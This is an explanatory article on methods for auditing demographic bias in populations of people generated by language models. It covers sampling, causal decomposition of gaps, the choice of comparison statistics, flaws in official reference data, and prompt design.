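# Auditing Demographic Disparities with Populations Generated by Language Models

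## What it means to treat a language model as a population

A language model is a program that continues a text, piece by piece, with words that are probable given the text so far. When a user asks for a description of a person, the model fills in details the request left out, such as a job, an income, an illness or a religion. Some researchers who audit these models for bias now collect thousands of such descriptions, code the details as data and analyse them much like survey responses. A *generated population* is the set of individuals that one model describes in repeated outputs under one stated prompt. If the women in it earn less than the men, the auditor can measure that disparity in the model's output as precisely as the budget allows. It is harder to determine whether the disparity also reflects some general picture of society that the model acquired in training, and the answer depends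 largely on how the auditor drew the population.

### One person, one row

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the procedure with a woman called Sophia. The prompt asks for a story about a White person, female, aged 24, and requires the story to mention education, income and whether the person smokes marijuana every month. The audited model, or *generator*, writes that Sophia has a bachelor's degree in environmental science, earns between $30,000 and $39,999 from a part-time job in an outdoor-gear shop, and smokes monthly with friends. An *annotator*, which can be a person or a program and is here a second language model, turns the story into coded values:

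| Race | Sex | Age | Education | Income | Monthly marijuana use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Female | 24 | Bachelor's | $30,000–$39,999 | 1 (yes) |

Each column is a *covariate*, a recorded characteristic of an individual. The prompt specified race, sex and age, and the generator supplied the rest. The data don't include the shop or the friends.

Suppose now that an auditor sends the same prompt a thousand times and 320 of the stories describe a monthly smoker (an invented figure). The estimate is 32%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points. This is an estimate of the probability that this generator writes a monthly smoker when given this prompt, not of how many 24-year-old White women in the United States smoke. Another million calls would shrink the margin almost to nothing but bring the estimate no closer to the actual smoking rate. An invented character like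 Sophia has no true demographic identity, so no single output is an error and only the distribution over many outputs can be assessed, as *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A thousand rows generated by a language model also do not represent a thousand separate people. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models fill in mental-health questionnaires for patients from 120 demographic groups, thirty times per group under each of two wordings, and treated the thirty replies as repeated draws from one response distribution. An auditor can compare the average of those replies with a real group's average but can't compare their spreads, because repeating one fixed description leaves out the differences between people that make up most of the real variation. Replies to the same prompt also share whatever is peculiar to that prompt,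 so they are not independent. If Keough had counted all 28,800 replies as independent, the standard errors would have been four to seven times too small.

### Sampling and temperature

Repeated stories differ because the software draws each piece of text at random. At every step the model assigns a score *z* to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, *T*, enters at the conversion:

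p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

At temperature *T* = 1, tokens are sampled with the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Suppose a story can continue in only two ways, giving the character a bachelor's degree with probability 60% or a high-school diploma with probability 40%. At *T* = 0.5, these probabilities become about 69% and 31%. As *T* approaches zero, the share of characters with a bachelor's degree approaches 100%, although the model itself has not changed. Plečko therefore samples at temperature 1 and switches off "top-p" filtering, which would discard the least likely tokens. Keough kept each provider's default because that is what users get if they don't change the settings.

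A high temperature does not guarantee a varied population, however. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions collapse onto a single output at any temperature, even though they can describe the full distribution accurately when asked directly. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) likewise found that answers bunched in a few categories when the model was given no description of the respondent, and that raising the temperature always spread them less than adding information about the respondent. An audit should record *modal generation*, in which the model returns the most typical person almost every time, because it is a real property of the output. But a thousand near-copies of one nurse reveal very little about what the model encodes about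 the variety among nurses.

### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

The rest of the statistical vocabulary fits in a small table. Imagine 1,000 generated adults, with sex and income both left to the generator (the counts are invented):

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 390 | 210 | 600 |
| Men | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells give the *joint* distribution. For example, 39% of these people are women earning under $50,000. The totals at the edges give the *marginal* distributions, with 60% women and 55% low earners. A *conditional* distribution is the distribution within one group. Among the women, 65% are low earners (390 of 600), compared with 40% among the men. The *gap* is the mean of an outcome in one group minus its mean in the other, here 25 percentage points.

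Marginal figures alone cannot show whether there is a gap. With the same totals, the generator could have written 330 low-earning women and 220 low-earning men, which is 55% of each sex, so there would be no gap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, describe the same problem when building artificial people from census totals. Drawing each attribute separately can produce a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

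The direction of conditioning also matters, since the share of low earners who are women (71% in the table) is a different quantity from the share of women who are low earners (65%). The marginal share of low earners depends on both the makeup of the population and what each group earns. With equal numbers of women and men and the same conditional shares, it would fall from 55% to 52.5%.

### The roles that variables play

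To explain where a gap comes from, the auditor has to assign each variable a place in an assumed causal order. In Plečko's example, race is the *protected attribute* (X), the characteristic whose groups the audit compares. The example compares White adults with African-American or Hispanic adults. Monthly marijuana use is the *outcome* (Y). Education and income are *mediators* (W), which means the auditor assumes that race affects them, partly through discrimination, and that they affect marijuana use. Age and sex are *confounders* (Z), characteristics that are associated with race but not caused by it, and that also affect the outcome.

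In the 2023 US drug-use survey that Plečko analysed, the minority group was younger than the White group, and younger people use more marijuana. The age difference alone would therefore make use more common in the minority group. Yet Plečko estimated that monthly use was about 1.8 percentage points lower among minority adults than among White adults. If a generator produced a gap of zero, an auditor would want to know whether the generated ages or the generated marijuana habits were wrong. Splitting the gap into causal effects is one way to find out.

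A variable's role depends on the question being asked. When Plečko turns to census data on pay, sex becomes the protected attribute, race becomes a confounder, and income changes from a mediator to the outcome. Generated data cannot confirm that these roles are assigned correctly, so the auditor has to defend the assignment.

Causal language is also useful here because it shows in what sense a language model resembles a population and not just a decision-maker. A *mechanism* is the rule, in the world or in a model, by which a variable's distribution depends on earlier variables. An ordinary predictive program, such as a credit scorer, replaces only one mechanism, since it takes an applicant's actual age, schooling and income and adds a prediction. A generator can supply all of them. Sophia's race, sex and age were fixed in advance, but the model supplied the links from those to a degree,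 from a degree to a salary, and from all of these to marijuana.

### Three designs

What an audit can estimate depends on which columns the prompt fixes.

In a *groups-stated* design, the auditor names the demographic group and leaves other covariates open, as with Sophia. The result is a conditional distribution, such as education or illness given race and sex. The auditor chooses the size of each group, so the sizes provide no information about the generator. Questionnaires can replace stories, as in Keough's study, and stories can be much looser than Plečko's. In *StereoTales* (2026), the prompt template specifies a character and a situation, and the model is asked to write about 200 words that reveal some of a long list of details, such as age, education, health, immigration status and housing. When the prompt specifies the demographic value, Zheng and colleagues call the audit an audit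 of portrayal.

A *role-stated* design specifies a role in the prompt and lets the model choose the demographics. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, leaving the models to choose each worker's name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth. They requested each profile in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one profile to balance the last. This design lets the auditor estimate demographic composition, such as the share of women among generated nurses.

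The *everything-open* design fixes only a setting. In the last stage of Plečko's procedure, the prompt gives a country, a year and a population (adults in the United States in 2023), and the generator fills in race, sex and age along with the rest. Unlike the other two designs, this one estimates the whole joint distribution, but its estimates are less precise. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the margin of error on the part of the racial gap that age, sex, education and income do not account for was 2.9 points when the demographics came from the survey and 8.3 when the model generated them too. *The Personality Trap* (2026) comes close to this design, since its prompts contained only answers to a personality test. The generated people were on average 28 to 32 years old, and 29% of those from GPT-4o were non-binary.

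A real population has a single joint distribution, from which every conditional share can be computed. This isn't guaranteed for a language model, because the share of nurses among women under one prompt and the share of women among nurses under another may not fit any single joint distribution. A generated population therefore describes a model's output under a particular prompt, and an auditor who attributes the results to the model without specifying the prompt claims more than the data support.

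### Matched pairs and simulated respondents

A matched-pair test, also called a correspondence experiment, uses similar prompts for a different purpose. The auditor writes the whole file, changes one demographic cue and asks for a decision. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted the method from research on human employers to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias, the two candidates in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini kept a startup pitch constant, varied the founder's name and university, and asked models whether to invest and how much.

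In a matched-pair test, the auditor would hold Sophia's degree fixed so that any difference in the decision must come from the cue. In a generated population, the model produces the degree, so it is one of the results. A model could therefore give otherwise identical applicants identical scores and still generate poorer lives for one group when left to invent the applicants. Whether disparities in scoring and generation tend to occur together is an empirical question. Matched-pair studies also disagree with one another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists studies with the same one-at-a-time design, some of which found favouritism toward women and minorities while others found penalties against minority applicants. Facchini adds that results can change over time. A year later, a model with the same name still favoured founders from elite universities, but only by about four fifths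 as much. A generated population is likewise specific to a model version and a date.

Simulated survey respondents, or "silicon samples", look even more like generated populations. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and asks it to answer a survey question as that person, hoping to avoid the cost of interviewing anyone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) states the assumption that each answer is a draw from the real people who match the description, so the draws together should approximate the public. The evidence for this assumption is divided. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups, a wider question that covers advice as well as simulation. They found that 29% of the papers concluded yes, 34% partly and 32% no.

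An audit does not need to assume that simulated people match real ones, because it studies the model. Li and colleagues found that simulated votes moved further from real election results as a language model wrote more of each voter's description, until in one experiment every US state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. This error is a failure for a pollster, but an auditor can use it as evidence of what models add when they fill in a person. The auditor must still assume that what a model writes under one prompt is informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

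### Origins in sentence completion

The method grew out of studies of much shorter texts. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older Google model complete openings such as "The woman worked as". They scored the completions for sentiment and for "regard", how highly a sentence would lead a reader to think of the group. They did not compare the jobs in them with any outside figures.

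In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) took single sentences that mention a main character from 402 works of contemporary fiction, had GPT-3 continue each one as a story, and compared the results with the books' own continuations. When a sentence left the character's gender unclear, GPT-3 sometimes wrote a woman in one continuation and a man in another. In these pairs of stories, which began with the same sentence, women were still associated more often with family and physical appearance, and men with politics and war.

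In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) compared jobs generated by GPT-2 with US labour statistics. They collected 396,000 completions, most of the form "The [group] woman works as a ..." or the same with a first name, and extracted the job titles automatically. GPT-2 concentrated women in a few jobs. The five most common accounted for 41% of generated women, compared with 17% of women in the US data, and 11% of generated women were nurses, compared with about 4% in reality. Kirk and colleagues also calculated women's share of each job, after rescaling their equal-sized groups to match the real workforce. By that measure, GPT-2 was *less* segregated than the United States. Its figure for women's share was on average 8.7 points too high in jobs where women hold under a quarter of positions, and 6.5 points too low where they hold over three quarters. Both results come from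 the same completions, but the first measures how women are distributed across jobs and the second measures the proportion of women within each job.

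## Deciding what to measure and what to compare it with

Zheng and colleagues prompted six language models 30 times each for a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0% of these posts and make up 49.8% of US residents, and an even split between two groups would give them 50.0%. Every model exceeded all three figures, so the choice of comparison affects only the size of the excess. If a model had written 40% women, it would have overrepresented them relative to actual chief executives but underrepresented them relative to the population or an even split.

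An auditor can't determine from the outputs alone which figure to compare them with. A *comparator* is any distribution that an auditor sets beside the generated population. It becomes a *target* only when the auditor gives reasons why the outputs should match it. Zheng and colleagues argue that audits usually omit these reasons, and they call this the "missing-target problem". The usual fairness tests don't supply a target, because they compare decisions or error rates among real people, such as loan applicants, and a set of invented executives has neither. Zheng and colleagues reviewed thirteen such criteria and found none that specifies a demographic mix. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats it as an open question whether results for "CEO" should show the sexes equally or match the sex ratio among real executives.

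### Three questions about one gap

An audit of gaps between groups has the same difficulty. The example below reuses the invented income table from the previous section and calls its generator A. Suppose that, according to a good survey, 55% of women and 40% of men in the real population earn under $50,000, and that the auditor has two more generators to test.

| Generator | Women under $50,000 | Men under $50,000 | Gap (points) | Groups differ? | Matches the survey? | Acceptable for simulating a pay survey? | Acceptable for sample offers to equally qualified applicants? |
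|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 40% | 25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | 55% | 40% | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 47% | 47% | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

An auditor can tell whether the model treats the groups differently from the generated data and their sampling error, but needs outside figures to tell whether the model's gap matches the real one. Plečko measures the two gaps separately and studies the difference between them, which is 10 points for generator A. An auditor should also check each group's share, since shares of 75% and 60% would reproduce the 15-point gap while getting both groups wrong. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on how the output will be used, which is why B and C change places in the last two columns.

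Auditors who check only whether groups differ can pass a faulty model. In the simulated mental-health patients that Keough studied, the Black–White difference was −0.131, compared with +0.330 in the population. An auditor looking for a large Black disadvantage would find none and clear the model, although the simulation had lost a disparity that a health planner needs to know about.

What would make a gap unacceptable? Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, require the auditor to name a harm or benefit, the factors that ought not to affect who gets it (morally arbitrary factors) and the factors that may justify a difference (morally decisive ones). Their condition for fairness is

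F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the benefit *b*, *s* and *s′* are any two values of the arbitrary factors, and *d* is a level of the decisive ones. For job offers the terms are easy to fill in: the benefit is salary, sex is arbitrary and qualifications are decisive. For characters in stories it is much less obvious what the benefit is or who receives it.

Even for job offers, equal treatment is a contested standard. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for pairs of identically qualified candidates but notes that supporters of affirmative action may want the disadvantaged candidate to win a tie. In the paper's experiment, six models were asked who was *likely* to do better in each of 697 such pairs and, separately, who *should*. For one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the privileged candidate would get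 the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when told to decide. GPT-5.5 returned an equal verdict both times. Across the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal verdicts more often under "should" than under "likely", by an average of 55 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gave them less often under "should", by an average of 14 points, but 2 points more often when the prompt did not insist on a single choice. A request for a story about a nurse or an executive doesn't specify whether the model should predict what is likely or decide what should happen, so the auditor cannot tell from the request alone whether a disparity is meant as a description.

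### The case for residents over jobholders

Zheng and colleagues build a target for such open requests in four steps, which they call commitments. An auditor can reject any of them and see what else must change.

Zheng and colleagues begin by asking what the outputs distribute and for what purpose. Their prompts ask for an invented person in a present-day society, so they treat the possibility of being depicted in a role as the good being distributed. The auditor must then say whose depiction counts, and why. Zheng and colleagues count residence as a reason because the prompt names a country and they adopt the premise that leaving out some of that country's people matters. They don't count incumbency, meaning currently holding the job. Who is an executive today depends on schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and even an accurate workforce table cannot show which of these influences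 should shape who appears in fiction.

The third step, after naming a public, is to decide what share each group in it should have. Zheng and colleagues weight every resident equally because they have no defended reason to do otherwise, so each group's share equals its share of the population. The target is therefore the same for every role, and women would be 49.8% of generated US nurses as well as of executives. The last step is to choose categories and official statistics that measure those shares.

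Giving each category an equal share weights people unequally when the categories differ in size. The US figures in the study use eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would receive 12.5%. Non-Hispanic Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of residents and non-Hispanic White people are 57.84%, so one Pacific Islander would count about 300 times as much as one White resident. The result also depends on how finely a statistical office divides people. "Asian" is one of eight US categories, while six of Canada's 13 categories name East, South or Southeast Asian groups. Equal shares would therefore make 12.5% of American characters and 46% of Canadian characters Asian, although Asian people make up about 6% and 16% of the two populations.

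Some auditors will want a corrective target that raises the visibility of excluded groups, but that aim doesn't determine how large each group's share should be. If a group is 10% of the population and the auditor gives its members triple weight, its share becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. With double weight it is 18%. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such corrections, but they ask auditors to state the groups, the weights and the reasons in advance. They also warn against giving extra weight to every small group, because a small group is not necessarily disadvantaged.

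To infer unfairness from a model's distance to a target, Zheng and colleagues need two further premises. The first is that unfairness in composition is the distance from the best-justified target. Someone who cares about a minimum level of visibility, or about the same stock character recurring, would rank models differently. The second is that the calculated score is close to that ideal distance, even though it relies on a finite sample, imperfect population statistics and a target chosen from the few options examined. More generations reduce only the sampling error. Zheng and colleagues therefore report divergences without calling any model unfair, which is the right reading of their results.

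### What AP-Bench measured

The AP-Bench benchmark contains 51,840 generations. Six models each completed 8,640 tasks in English, which combined 12 places, six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner), two formats and two kinds of prompt, with each combination repeated 30 times. One kind of prompt didn't mention demographics, while the other required the text to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but didn't suggest any values. An automated annotator recorded only what the text stated about the main character.

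The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated distribution *q* and the comparator *p*:

JSD(q, p) = H(m) − ½H(q) − ½H(p)

Here *m* is the average of *q* and *p*, and H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that generated only women as US executives would score 0.31 against residents and 0.46 against actual executives.

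When demographics were required, the models' average scores for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation ranged from 0.508 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 0.606 (Qwen3.7-Max) against the population targets. Chance cannot explain scores this high, because models that matched the targets exactly would have scored no more than about 0.033 with samples of this size.

The averages do obscure large differences between attributes. Scores ranged from 0.231 to 0.344 for religion, 0.380 to 0.599 for race or ethnicity, and 0.776 to 0.933 for sexual orientation. In the six places with usable figures, between 94% and 98% of people are heterosexual, so Claude Sonnet 5 could score 0.933 only by writing very few heterosexual characters. Requiring the models to state an orientation may have encouraged this, and Zheng and colleagues caution that these figures do not describe what the models write when they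 aren't asked for demographics. When the prompt left demographics out, the texts gave too little information to compare anything except gender.

Zheng and colleagues then kept every generation but replaced the population targets with equal shares. Scores for individual combinations of attribute, place, role and format moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The models' overall scores moved much less because increases and decreases offset each other. GPT-5.6's overall score fell from 0.561 to 0.493, although its scores for individual combinations moved by an average of 0.355. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the switch would have changed the result for 12.8% to 40.0% of the combinations, weighted as in the overall score.

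Workforce figures had a similar effect in a smaller test of gender in US stories. One set of nurses and one set of engineers were all women. When the comparator changed from the population to the workforce, the measured gap became much smaller for the nurses and much larger for the engineers, although the text was the same. This effect of the comparator is the study's firmest result, because it holds whichever target a reader prefers.

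### When fidelity is the better standard

The most doubtful step in the argument for residents is how it reads the prompt. "A CEO in the United States" names a job as well as a country, and Zheng and colleagues concede that the prompt need not be read as a request about residents. Someone who reads only about female executives gets a false impression of American business, whatever the author intended. Using the same target for every role also requires exceptions, which the rule permits when someone can defend them, as with the religion of a rabbi.

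Workforce figures help an auditor tell whether a model copies a real disparity or exaggerates it, even if the auditor rejects those figures as a target. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) scored the same models against both real-world shares and even ones. The models matched neither. Their gender mix by occupation was closer to reality than to an even split, but they tended to exaggerate the real skew in jobs such as software development, where women are 21% of the US workforce. A comparison with an even split alone would have counted both copying and exaggeration as bias, without distinguishing them. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise use labour statistics as a consistent yardstick in their audit of 41 occupations, and explicitly not as a norm.

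Fidelity is the right target when the user wants a stand-in for real people, such as synthetic patients for planning a clinic, a simulated workforce for testing payroll software, or trial respondents for a questionnaire. The generated population should then be compared with the one it simulates, so hospital staff should be compared with workforce data and voters with data on the electorate. Fidelity is also the right target for historical scenes. Anthis and colleagues recall the controversy of February 2024, when Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in images even when the prompt specified soldiers or politicians from settings where nearly all were men of European descent.

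The argument for using residents as the comparison is stronger for open-ended fiction, example characters in textbooks and stock biographies, because nobody has asked for a sample of jobholders. Material for a particular audience or language community may need a different reference population. Developers can also pursue fidelity and correction as separate goals. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a single method twice, once on whether its stories reproduce the disparities of a reference population and once on whether it can remove selected sources of those disparities.

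### Faults in the reference data

Once an auditor has settled on a comparator in principle, the published figures have problems of their own.

Job titles cause many mismatches between a generated population and its benchmark. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, uses 46% as the share of women among "cleaners". That figure is a weighted average of janitors (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). A generator that made 85% of its cleaners women would be 39 percentage points too high against the average, 56 too high for janitors and 4 too low for maids and housekeeping cleaners. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations, a far wider group than most readers would picture. The auditor should decide what a title means before seeing the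 outputs, and may need to make the prompt more specific.

Racial categories can overlap or leave people out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* counts 161.3 million workers for 2025, of whom 121.7 million are White, 20.8 million Black and 12.2 million Asian. About 6.6 million belong to none of these groups. The table also lists 32.1 million Hispanic workers, who may be of any race and so can appear twice. An auditor who treated the four columns as separate groups would overcount the workforce by 25.5 million and put the White share at 65% instead of 75%.

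Other groups have no official figure. Of AP-Bench's 12 places, only five had usable statistics on race or ethnicity and six on sexual orientation. The sources for sex recorded only two values, so an auditor has no figure to compare with the number of non-binary characters that some models write. Zheng and colleagues made no comparison where data were missing, which is better than borrowing another country's figures. Even where data exist, a character may not fit the official categories. In 28.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's texts, the stated race or ethnicity did not fit the national scheme. Dropping such characters is defensible only if the auditor reports how many there were.

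Survey weights adjust for some kinds of people being more likely than others to end up in the sample. Suppose a survey interviews 500 younger and 500 older adults in a country where 30% of adults are younger, and finds that 30% of the younger group and 10% of the older group use marijuana. The raw average is 20%, but the weighted estimate for the country is 16%. An auditor who ignores the weights compares the model with the sample instead of the population. Agencies also revise weights after publication. SAMHSA, the US agency that runs the drug-use survey Plečko analysed, warns that its estimates for 2021 may differ from those it first published because of such revisions. It also changed its questions on inhalants in 2024.

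The date of the comparison data matters for a similar reason. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*, the White share of US workers fell from 75.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 73.1% a year later. The bureau updates its population estimates every January, so some of that fall may come from the revision rather than a change in who has a job. The annual averages for 2025 also leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection.

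*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) shows how much the choice of official count can matter. The study compares the mix of sex, age and province in a fixed set of a million artificial Korean profiles with several official counts. A statistical model drew those attributes and a language model wrote only the descriptions, so the study tests the choice of reference data rather than a generator. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. The distance was 0.0056 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, 0.0181 against the resident register for April 2026 and as high as 0.0222 against the register for another month. The profiles appeared to underrepresent people over 70 by 1.13 percentage points when compared with the April 2026 register, but this shortfall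 almost disappeared when the January 2025 register was used.

Raking, which reweights the profiles to match the official totals for sex, age and province, cut the spread across months to about a fifth of its original size. As Song and Hong point out, it could not make the simulated answers within each group realistic. Differences of this size would change the conclusion about a dataset already tuned to official figures, but would barely affect the one about AP-Bench, where the same measure ranged from 0.639 to 0.721.

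Before generating anything, an auditor can calculate the most that a change of comparator could move a model's score. Zheng and colleagues show that when the score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this limit is the distance between the two comparators, measured the same way. The distance between executives (33.0% women) and residents (49.8% women) is about 0.15. For the model that writes only female executives, the score moves by 0.12, from 0.56 against residents to 0.68 against executives.

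## Writing the prompt and drawing the sample

After choosing a comparator, the auditor must write a prompt that describes the same people. The one-sentence request behind Sophia's story is a shorter, looser version of Plečko's working prompt. Each part of the full prompt specifies something the analysis needs, and most parts can also change what the model writes.

### One prompt, part by part

Plečko first tells the model that it is a data generator and then states the population, which is adults aged 18 or over living in the United States in 2023. Without that line, the stories might be set in another country or period and describe people the survey doesn't cover. For the pay data, Plečko narrows the population to employed adults. However, calling the model a data generator and naming a year may steer it toward published statistics and away from the characters it would write for an ordinary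 user.

The known facts come next, in the form "race = White", with age given in bands such as 30–34 years. These facts determine which group a story belongs to. Plečko also requires each story to mention every fact exactly once, so race appears even where a writer would normally leave it out. This makes the character's group clear but also draws attention to it.

The prompt lists the unknown facts below the known ones, with their permitted values: six levels of education, seven income brackets, and "no" or "yes" for marijuana. These lists make the stories easy to code, though the results can read like a completed form. In Plečko's sample output, a woman called Sarah has "a Bachelor's or higher degree". The lists also limit which gaps the audit can find. The top income bracket is anything above $75,000, so a lawyer on $80,000 and a surgeon on $400,000 have the same recorded income. Variable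 names need care too. Plečko describes the outcome as "monthly" use in one line and "last month" use in another, and someone who tried marijuana once last month fits only the second description.

The order of the facts may matter because the model writes from left to right. If the degree comes first, the salary depends on the degree, and if the salary comes first, the dependence runs the other way. Plečko lists education, income and marijuana in their assumed causal order but doesn't require the story to follow it. (Moving a variable from the unknown list to the known one is also how Plečko builds the staged datasets used to trace where a gap changes.)

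The remaining rules limit each story to 200 words to hold down the cost, forbid headings and lists, and require a pair of tags around the story so that a program can find it. The tight limit may also encourage stock characters, since the required facts leave little room for anything else. Even with these instructions, the stories don't always make every variable's value clear. A human annotator checked 140 randomly chosen story-variable pairs, and in 4.9% of them the value was unclear from the text.

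### Stories, fields and answer lists

An auditor could request coded values instead of a story, as Keough did with questionnaire scores. Coded values need no annotator, and a program can detect a missing value immediately, but stories are closer to what users request. Neither Plečko nor Keough generated the same people in both formats, so we can't tell from their studies how much a gap depends on the format.

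Some indirect evidence suggests that the type of text matters. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups defined by race and gender. They counted "marked words", terms that appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. In every model, the count varied more between groups in the self-descriptions than in the shorter bios. Length may explain part of this difference, because a longer text has more room for such words.

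A model may also favour certain positions in a list of answers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to write 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B. An auditor can check whether a model favours certain positions in a list of income brackets by shuffling the brackets between calls.

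Free text avoids the list but produces phrases such as "a comfortable salary" that fit no income bracket. It may also lose more outputs to refusals. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *No for Some, Yes for Others* that models refused more often when they could answer freely than when they had to return a label, although the tasks were text classification, not storytelling. A reasonable compromise is to list the values for variables that must match a survey and run a smaller free-text sample to check whether the gap remains without the list.

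### Labels, names and point of view

Lutz and colleagues also tested different ways of introducing a persona in a prompt. They indicated the group with an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category and value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They combined each of these with a direct instruction ("You are..."), a third-person instruction ("Think of..."), or a short interview in which the persona states the details. They used two phrasings of each combination.

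The table shows how four of these changes affected the spread between groups, measured as the standard deviation of the marked-word count across groups. Negative figures mean the groups became more alike.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name instead of explicit label | −5.9 | −3.2 | −7.3 | −3.5 | −11.4 |
| Interview instead of "You are..." | −5.3 | −2.9 | −4.9 | −2.6 | −10.0 |
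| "Think of..." instead of "You are..." | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Second phrasing instead of first | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

All the figures in the first two rows are statistically significant, and none in the last two are. Small rewordings therefore had little effect on this measure, but how the prompt conveyed the group had a large one. How the prompt conveyed the group affected survey answers less. For OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from real Americans' answers was 0.12 when the prompt combined labels with an interview and about 0.14 otherwise, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

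Lutz and colleagues recommend names and interviews to people who want less stereotyped simulations. An auditor has a different aim and shouldn't choose a prompt because it makes the model look better. A name may shrink a gap because it conveys the group less clearly. It can also convey something unintended, as when some surnames associated with Black Americans led the models to write about residents of France. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adds that the demographic signal in a name varies across languages, cultures and time.

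The direction of a gap can also depend on the cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, dialect or earlier conversations, and measured how far each answer shifted from the one given without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 under the same cue, while the shifts for the same group under different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others White users. The study tested real-time requests for advice rather than invented lives, but its results are a strong reason not to treat one cue as a measure of "race" in general.

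Explicit labels are still the natural choice for an audit like Plečko's, because they match the survey's categories and leave no doubt about the group. But an audit that uses them measures how the model responds to a label. Wang, Yen and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models eight earlier answers from a real survey respondent, along with a demographic profile that sometimes belonged to a randomly chosen stranger. Differences between groups followed the demographics in the profile more than those of the person who had given the answers. A gap found with labels may therefore not appear when a model has to infer someone's race from other details.

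The evidence for choosing between first and third person is weaker. Keough's simulated psychiatric patients scored 0.32 points higher on a 24-point depression scale when the prompt was written as a clinician's record than when it was written as a self-description. The difference was 0.74 points for DeepSeek-V3 and undetectable for GPT-4o-mini. Point of view may not account for the whole difference, because Keough collected the two sets twelve days apart and the prompts requested different lengths for a list that the analysis didn't use.

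### One person per call

Generating many people in one reply saves money, and the results can look more balanced. Zhao and colleagues asked eleven models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 stated distributions. When all the numbers came in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. When each number came from a separate call, ten of the eleven models failed on all 15. In a single reply, the earlier numbers are part of the text the model continues, so it can adjust later numbers to compensate.

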